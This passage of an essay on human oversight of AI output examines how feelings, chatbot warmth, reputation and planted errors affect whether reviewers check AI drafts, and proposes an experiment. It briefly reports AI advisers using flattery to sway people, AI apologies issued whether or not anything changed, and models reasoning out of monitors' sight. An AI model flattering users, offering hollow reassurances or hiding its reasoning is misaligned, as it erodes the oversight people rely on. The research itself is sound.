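The diagram's effect fits poorly with the certainty account of emotion and scrutiny. People who saw it were less sure of their own answers than people who were shown no uncertainty information (3.96 versus 4.25 out of 5), yet they checked less. Perhaps studying the diagram felt like checking. One participant said they hadn't verified the answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The experiment also used uncertainty scores like those current models produce, which are often too low for wrong answers,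 so accurate scores might work better.

Some models also show their reasoning, but this cue is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Warmth seems to increase agreement with both right and wrong answers. The friendly style that Yazan and colleagues tested multiplied the odds of agreeing with right answers by an estimated 1.9, almost the same as for wrong answers, though the result for right answers fell just short of significance (p = .057). The study compared a warm chatbot with a slightly less warm one, since people rated the friendly version 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral version 4.78.

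If anything, warmth may be a reason for caution. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with an adviser changing someone's mind. That is only a correlation, and an assistant may flatter people who are already starting to agree with it.

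Yazan's participants also guessed how hard each question would be for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was hard were much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer, but they rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. Familiarity with a topic made people more likely to accept wrong answers, perhaps because a plausible mistake fitted what they half remembered.

### Reputation and description

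People often have an opinion of an AI system before it has done anything for them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance on the assistants tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. When people saw the correct answers after each conversation, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more. This suggests that the AI advisers benefited from a reputation the human advisers did not have, although the AI advisers may also have argued better.

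A single description can change how people see a system. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which 310 people talked for about half an hour to a chatbot offering mental health support. The researchers told some of them that it cared about its users, some that it had no motives and some that it was manipulative. Within each type of chatbot, all three groups used the same system. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who heard the caring description also rated the chatbot as more effective.

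The description then affected the conversation. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, which made its replies warmer, and the difference grew as they talked. A chatbot can respond to a user's good opinion in ways that seem to confirm it, whereas a car doesn't drive more smoothly because its passenger likes it. According to MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, the study was done partly because users are starting to see chatbots as companions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting them this way also changes what people think is going on inside them.

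The MIT experiment measured ratings and the tone of conversations. It didn't measure whether people followed bad advice or checked anything. Advice about someone's mood often can't be checked the way a claim report can. The experiment shows that people's impressions of an AI system's motives can differ widely even when the system is the same.

### Three ways the vehicle finding could fail to carry over

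In the vehicle experiments, good driving made people feel better and trust the car more, and passengers who watched a bad ride felt clearly more hostile and anxious than they did after a good one. AI output may cause no emotion, so readers of convincing text might feel the same whether it is right or wrong. A reviewer might approve a draft with a wrong figure, feel nothing in particular and open the next one. She may enjoy getting through the queue, but she would enjoy that just as much if every figure were wrong. Experimenters could test this by asking people how they feel after right and wrong outputs, before revealing which is which.

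Even if an emotion arises, it might depend on the conversation rather than the accuracy of the output. Someone could feel good about a chatbot because it is friendly, because it praises her question or because a colleague called it caring. This feeling could raise her trust, in line with premise 2, but would make her more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. Suppose it raises her acceptance of all drafts, right or wrong, from 70% to 80%. If 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, she accepts 98 more right ones and two more wrong ones, which might be an improvement. If 200 are wrong, she accepts 80 more right ones and 20 more wrong ones. The feeling is therefore much more dangerous with a bad system, and it doesn't help her recognise one.

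The emotion might also come after the decision. A driver who feels the car lurch can still grab the wheel. A reviewer who approves 50 reports a day might not hear about her first mistake until 60 working days later. By then she will have approved another 3,000 reports, about 60 of them wrong if the error rate is 2%. Her regret may make her more careful, but the supplier may have updated the system since, and it may now make different mistakes. Anticipated emotion partly avoids this problem, because she can imagine the regret before she approves a report. But she has to think of what could go wrong unprompted, whereas in a car the danger reminds people of it.

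### Could weaker cues give emotion more influence?

The lack of cues might instead make emotion more important for AI overseers than for drivers. If people can't see how well a system performs, they have to rely on something else, and their feelings are always available. A simple model treats trust as a weighted average of what the evidence suggests and what the person's feelings suggest:

trust = w × evidence + (1 − w) × feeling

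If a passenger's trust in a car depends 90% on evidence (w = 0.9) and 10% on feeling, feeling one point better about the car raises her trust by 0.1 points. If a reviewer has so little evidence that the split is 50-50, feeling one point better about the AI raises her trust by 0.5 points. But if drafts produce feelings only a fifth as strong as car rides do, her feelings change by 0.2 points when the passenger's would change by one, and her trust again changes by only 0.1 points. Emotion therefore matters more at a desk than in a car only if the greater weight on feelings more than offsets their lower strength.

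Some findings support the idea that feelings and first impressions matter more when evidence is scarce. Liking predicted reliance in Merritt's X-ray task early on, when people had seen little of the aid's work, and Faraji-Rad and Pham found that uncertain people gave their mood more weight. In the ride experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, what people saw the car do outweighed what they had read about its risks. In the MIT experiment, half the participants talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, a much cruder program from the 1960s. The description of the chatbot had a larger effect with GPT-3, which also fits the idea. Perhaps ELIZA's failings were so obvious that people noticed them even after a kind description. However, GPT-3 was also better at responding warmly to warm messages, which would produce the same result.

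Yazan and colleagues suggest that their friendly chatbot increased agreement with wrong answers because people were more uncertain about those answers. Their estimates don't support this explanation well, since friendliness had nearly the same effect on agreement with right answers. None of the experiments by Yazan and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues, or Jones and colleagues measured what people felt, so a belief, such as the belief that AI is usually right, may have taken the place of performance cues, rather than a feeling.

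Even if emotion matters more for AI overseers, that wouldn't be enough to support premise 5. In the vehicle experiments, people's feelings followed the quality of the driving. If a reviewer's feelings come from a chatbot's manner or reputation instead, experiments on good and bad driving can't show how strongly those feelings affect her.

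## When appraisal theory predicts that checking stops

Appraisal theory predicts that checking should stop based on two of the appraisals behind an emotion: how certain an overseer feels that an AI system's output is right, and whether she thinks it affects her goals. If she feels certain, she has little reason to look for evidence, and if she thinks the output doesn't affect her goals, she has even less. The predictions in the table are derived from the theory, because nobody has yet run an experiment that shows which feelings make an overseer stop checking.

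| Emotion about the output | Pleasant | Certain | Matters to her goals | Predicted checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Falls, and she approves |
| Hope | Yes | No | Yes | Continues |
| Worry | No | No | Yes | Rises |
| Anger or contempt | No | Yes | Yes | Falls, and she rejects |
| Indifference | Neither | Either | No | Stops, and she does whatever is quickest |

An angry or contemptuous insurance reviewer checks as little as a contented one, but she errs by rejecting good reports rather than accepting wrong ones. She thinks she already knows the report is bad, so she sends it back unread. Her over-reliance rate would be 0%, because it counts only the wrong reports a reviewer accepts. An experimenter would have to count the good reports she rejects to notice a problem.

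Contented and indifferent reviewers would both approve reports unread, but appraisal theory predicts that they would respond differently to news of more errors. If the insurer announced that the error rate had tripled, the contented reviewer would feel less certain and should start opening claim files again, while the indifferent reviewer would carry on as before. The indifferent reviewer should start checking only if errors affected her, for example because she had to answer the complaints herself. The theory also implies that she has no particular preference for approving reports, so if rejecting a report took one click and approving it took five, she should reject reports unread.

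### Where the theories disagree

Suppose three reviewers have seen the same hundred reports and each estimates that 2% of reports are wrong, but one feels contented, one hopeful and one neutral. The valence account, which explains scrutiny by how pleasant a feeling is, predicts that the contented and hopeful reviewers will both check less than the neutral one. The plain decision rule predicts that all three will check equally, because their estimates, the stakes and the effort of checking are the same. Appraisal theory predicts that only the contented reviewer will check less.

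A reviewer who looks forward to a free afternoon knows that it is coming, so the feeling isn't hope in this sense, and appraisal theory should treat it more like contentment. The enthusiastic students in the first experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues also knew that something pleasant was coming, so their greater acceptance of weak arguments doesn't count against the prediction about hope.

Contentment may change the reviewer's estimate of how many reports are wrong. If it lowers her estimate from 2% to 1%, she can check less and still follow the decision rule. Emotion would then have caused the lapse by distorting a belief. If she still says 2% but opens fewer files, either the rule doesn't describe how she decides or she acts on a different probability from the one she reports.

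### Adding emotion to the decision rule

The rule that a check is worth making when p × d × L > c leaves out emotion, but different feelings fit into different terms. Worry and contentment should change p, the probability of an error. Expected regret should change L, because it makes a missed error worse for the reviewer. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' distinction between worry, which involves uncertainty, and expected regret, which doesn't. The expected pleasure of finishing early should add to c, because opening files delays it.

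Suppose 2% of reports are wrong, a missed error costs $1,000, and opening a file costs $15 and always reveals any error. The other figures in the table are invented, because no experiment has measured how much contentment lowers the probability of error that people use when deciding whether to open a file.

| Reviewer's state | Felt probability of an error | Loss that counts for her | Felt loss per unopened file | Felt cost of opening it | Opens it? |
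|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or hopeful | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $15 | Yes |
| Worried | 3% | $1,000 | $30 | $15 | Yes |
| Contented | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | $15 | No |
| Contented, but expects regret | 1% | $1,800 | $18 | $15 | Yes |
| Expects to enjoy finishing early | 2% | $1,000 | $20 | $21 | No |
| Indifferent | 2% | $0 | $0 | $15 | No |

The contented reviewer stops checking because she expects an unopened file to cost the insurer $10, less than the $15 cost of checking it. She is mistaken, because the true error rate is still 2%, so each unopened file costs the insurer $20 on average and saves $15. If she also expects to feel regret that she would pay $800 to avoid, she counts a missed error as an $1,800 loss. Her expected loss per unopened file rises to $18, and she starts checking again. Any regret worth more than $500 would be enough. But if she would find out about only half of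 the errors she missed, the expected regret per missed error is worth $400, her expected loss per unopened file is $14, and she leaves the file closed.

If contentment halves the probability of error that an overseer feels, it leads her to make a mistake only when the true error rate is between 1.5% and 3%. She is right to stop checking below 1.5%, and she still checks above 3%. Contentment should therefore cause mistakes mostly on borderline outputs. An experiment that used only obviously risky outputs could find no effect even if contentment reduces checking on borderline ones.

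The rule also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that higher stakes can make up for a lower felt probability of error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports experiments in which access to AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence in their answers, and putting money at stake did not make them more willing to withhold an answer. Withholding an answer is different from checking one, but someone who feels certain may never think about the consequences of an error, and then the regret she would feel can't influence her.

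### One reviewer, from first use to routine

Suppose the insurer gives the reviewer a new AI system that drafts reports and answers questions about them. On the first morning, she wants it to work but doesn't know whether it will, so she is hopeful and a little worried. Both emotions involve uncertainty, so the theory predicts that she will open most of the files. If colleagues had already convinced her that the system was excellent, though, she might skim from the start.

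After a run of good reports, she knows what to expect, and her hope turns into contentment. Appraisal theory predicts that she will then open fewer files, and so does the decision rule, because she has learned something about the error rate. Appraisal theory also predicts that her checking will fall further than her evidence justifies. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," which fits either explanation.

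She then happens to open a file and finds that the draft dropped a zero from the damage figure. Unless she can explain the error, she should become worried and open every file. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how long such an effect lasts by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the tests missed, such as ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (p = .046).

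Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but the effect wears off quickly. The figures support only part of this. People fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure, so the failure raised the rate by about 11 points at most. If the effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, who may have been worse than the others at finding defects. The researchers did not ask about emotions, and heart rate and breathing didn't differ reliably between the three kinds of task.

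When the reviewer points out the missing zero, the system replies that it is sorry, has corrected the figure and will take more care with amounts. A language model can produce this reply whether or not anything has changed, but the reply affects several of her appraisals. The cause seems clear, the system seems to have accepted responsibility, and the problem seems under control. The theory therefore predicts that she will stop checking sooner after an apology than after a silent correction. It predicts that she will keep checking for longer if the system replies that the cause is unknown and other reports might be affected.

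Khan and Buck's drone game gives some reason to doubt that apologies soothe people, although every apology came with the news that a warning had been false. In a better experiment, researchers would tell all participants about the same error, vary only the apology, and count how many of the next twenty files each person opened.

After a quiet week, the reviewer returns to her routine. She should feel certain again sooner than she did the first time, because she now has an explanation for the only error she has seen. If months pass without a complaint, she may also stop feeling that the reports have much to do with her, and her contentment will turn into indifference. The theory predicts that a reminder of the error rate will then no longer get her to check.

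The theory makes a prediction only if researchers know what people feel before seeing whether those people check. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory could explain almost anything this reviewer did by choosing the emotion afterwards, saying that she was still worried if she kept checking after the apology, or content if she stopped.

### An experiment to compare the theories

Researchers could give about 700 people 40 claim reports to approve or reject, with the claim file one click away. Everyone would first see an identical set of 40 practice reports, one of them marked as wrong, so they would all have the same evidence about the system. The researchers would then randomly assign them to write about a memory of feeling contented, hopeful or worried, or about something that produces little emotion.

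A pretest would have to show that the contented and hopeful memories were equally pleasant but differed in certainty. The neutral topic should leave people less contented than writing about laundry did in the study by Griskevicius and colleagues. The task should also be short, because the moods that Zieger and colleagues induced had faded by the end of their driving sessions.

The stakes should make checking only just worthwhile, so that a small change in how likely an error feels can change the decision to check. Suppose that opening a file costs a participant 15 cents and missing an error costs $10. If one report in 40 contains an error, leaving a file closed costs 25 cents on average, so checking is worthwhile. If contentment makes an error feel half as likely, the expected loss seems to be only 12.5 cents, and checking no longer seems worthwhile. The one planted error should come near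 the end, because catching it earlier could change how participants feel and behave afterward.

After the writing task, participants would rate their emotions and separately estimate how many of the next 100 reports would be wrong. Being asked about errors might remind people to check, so the researchers should ask only half the participants for this estimate at that stage and compare the two halves.

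The main outcome would be the share of files people opened. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly recorded link clicks and web searches. Each person would provide 40 observations of checking but only one of whether they caught an error, so a difference in checking would be easier to detect than a difference in errors caught. With 175 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the contentment and hope groups.

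The researchers should also define in advance what counts as stopping, such as leaving ten files in a row unopened. Someone who opened half the files at random would have less than a 2% chance of doing this over 40 reports, so a run that long would usually indicate a real change in how often they check.

Opening a file doesn't guarantee a useful check. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 hidden-defect tasks, but in just 35 their checks of the task's requirements produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. People were only slightly less confident when they failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place.

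A better measure would record whether people looked at the relevant page. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Verifying each of the aid's diagnoses required certain readings, and the experimenters calculated what share of them each student looked at. Students who later caught a wrong diagnosis had been looking at 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who missed it. However, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything needed to recognize that it was wrong.

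The size of the planted error matters too. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, provides a rough guide. Experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Overall, they caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. If 2% of reports were wrong, reviewers with the same overall rates would be right in only about one objection in twelve, so the experiment should count false alarms as well as misses.

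If contented and hopeful people opened as many files as neutral people, the plain decision rule would have passed a serious test. If both groups opened fewer, the result would favour the valence account. If only the contented group opened fewer, it would favour appraisal theory. The error estimates would then help to show whether contentment had changed what people believed, but not conclusively, because people who give the same estimate may still differ in how certain they feel.

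### Planted errors as a remedy

Planted errors could also help keep overseers attentive. Many airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which tests the screeners and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. If an overseer missed a planted error, her employer could give her a break, different work or more training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers, and says that nobody has run or published such a test of the reviewers.

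Planted errors can work through certainty only if they make the reviewer less sure about the next real report. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that experiencing failures can do this better than hearing about them. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults in training, where it failed to report two of ten. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the students who had experienced failures overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. By the second missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, apparently because the students who had only been warned had now experienced a failure too. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the first difference was large.

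However, students who had seen the aid miss faults became more careful about missed faults but not about wrong diagnoses. About three-quarters of the students in both groups followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. This helps reconcile the result with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. Training may prevent particular errors without making people more sceptical in general.

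Research on visual search suggests the same thing. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people got better at finding a rare tool when another kind of tool appeared often. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. An insurer that plants only wrong amounts should therefore expect its reviewers to check amounts and still miss a misread policy exclusion.

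The effect may also be short-lived. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one helped people find rare targets. That remedy was to insert short blocks in which half the images contained a target and people learned whether they had been right. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of such blocks fades within a few dozen images, so they tried mixing extra targets in throughout. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and they told people about the extra targets.

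In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra targets. In a second experiment with more realistic images, the extra targets led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial, but they were comparing the method with having two people read every image, which is more protection than most AI overseers have.

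*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets are rare, people need much more evidence before they report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to recognise targets doesn't reliably change. Small studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average. If planted errors mainly make people quicker to suspect an error, they may suit the insurance reviewer better than a radiologist, because the reviewer can settle her suspicion by opening a $15 file, while a radiologist's false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan.

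Feedback could make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that the image contained no target. An insurer should therefore tell the reviewer promptly when she misses a planted error, but not congratulate her on every correct approval.

A missed error also has to matter to the reviewer, and she has to think that she should have opened the file. After people in the coding experiment saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked more relevant things, though no more often. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, since nobody did the second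 round without seeing their results first.

Planting errors to test reviewers could also backfire if they suspect a trap. A reviewer who believes that her manager planted every error she finds has no reason to doubt the real system. She may learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if they look artificial, or blame her manager for tricking her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work to improve it. According to appraisal theory, an angry reviewer may also reject reports without examining them, and her test results would look excellent because she would reject every report that contained a planted error.

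She also has to believe that checking works. If the planted errors are so subtle that she misses them even with the file open, she may decide that checking is useless and stop. She can catch errors that are too obvious without opening the file. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool, such as one that made a counter go down when the student needed it to go up. Among 55 students, those who more often accepted suggestions by pressing the tab key failed more of these tests (ρ = 0.73). This is partly true by definition, because accepting a planted suggestion counted as failing. Failing the tests was only weakly related to how well a student's finished program worked (ρ = −0.17), so missing a planted error may be a poor guide to the quality of someone's final work.

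Planted errors take time as well. To raise the apparent error rate from 2% to 10%, the insurer would have to add about nine planted errors to every hundred real reports and, before paying the claims, remove any that the reviewer missed. If only 0.5% of real reports were wrong, leaving a file unopened would cost $5 on average. If she spent $15 opening it because of the planted errors, $10 would be wasted.

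None of these studies measured emotion, so planted errors may work only by raising people's estimate of the error rate. An experiment could test this by giving one group of reviewers a statistic about the error rate and another group planted errors, chosen so that both groups ended up with the same estimate. If reviewers who had missed planted errors then opened more files than the first group, something besides the estimate would have made them check. Worry and expected regret would be the obvious candidates.
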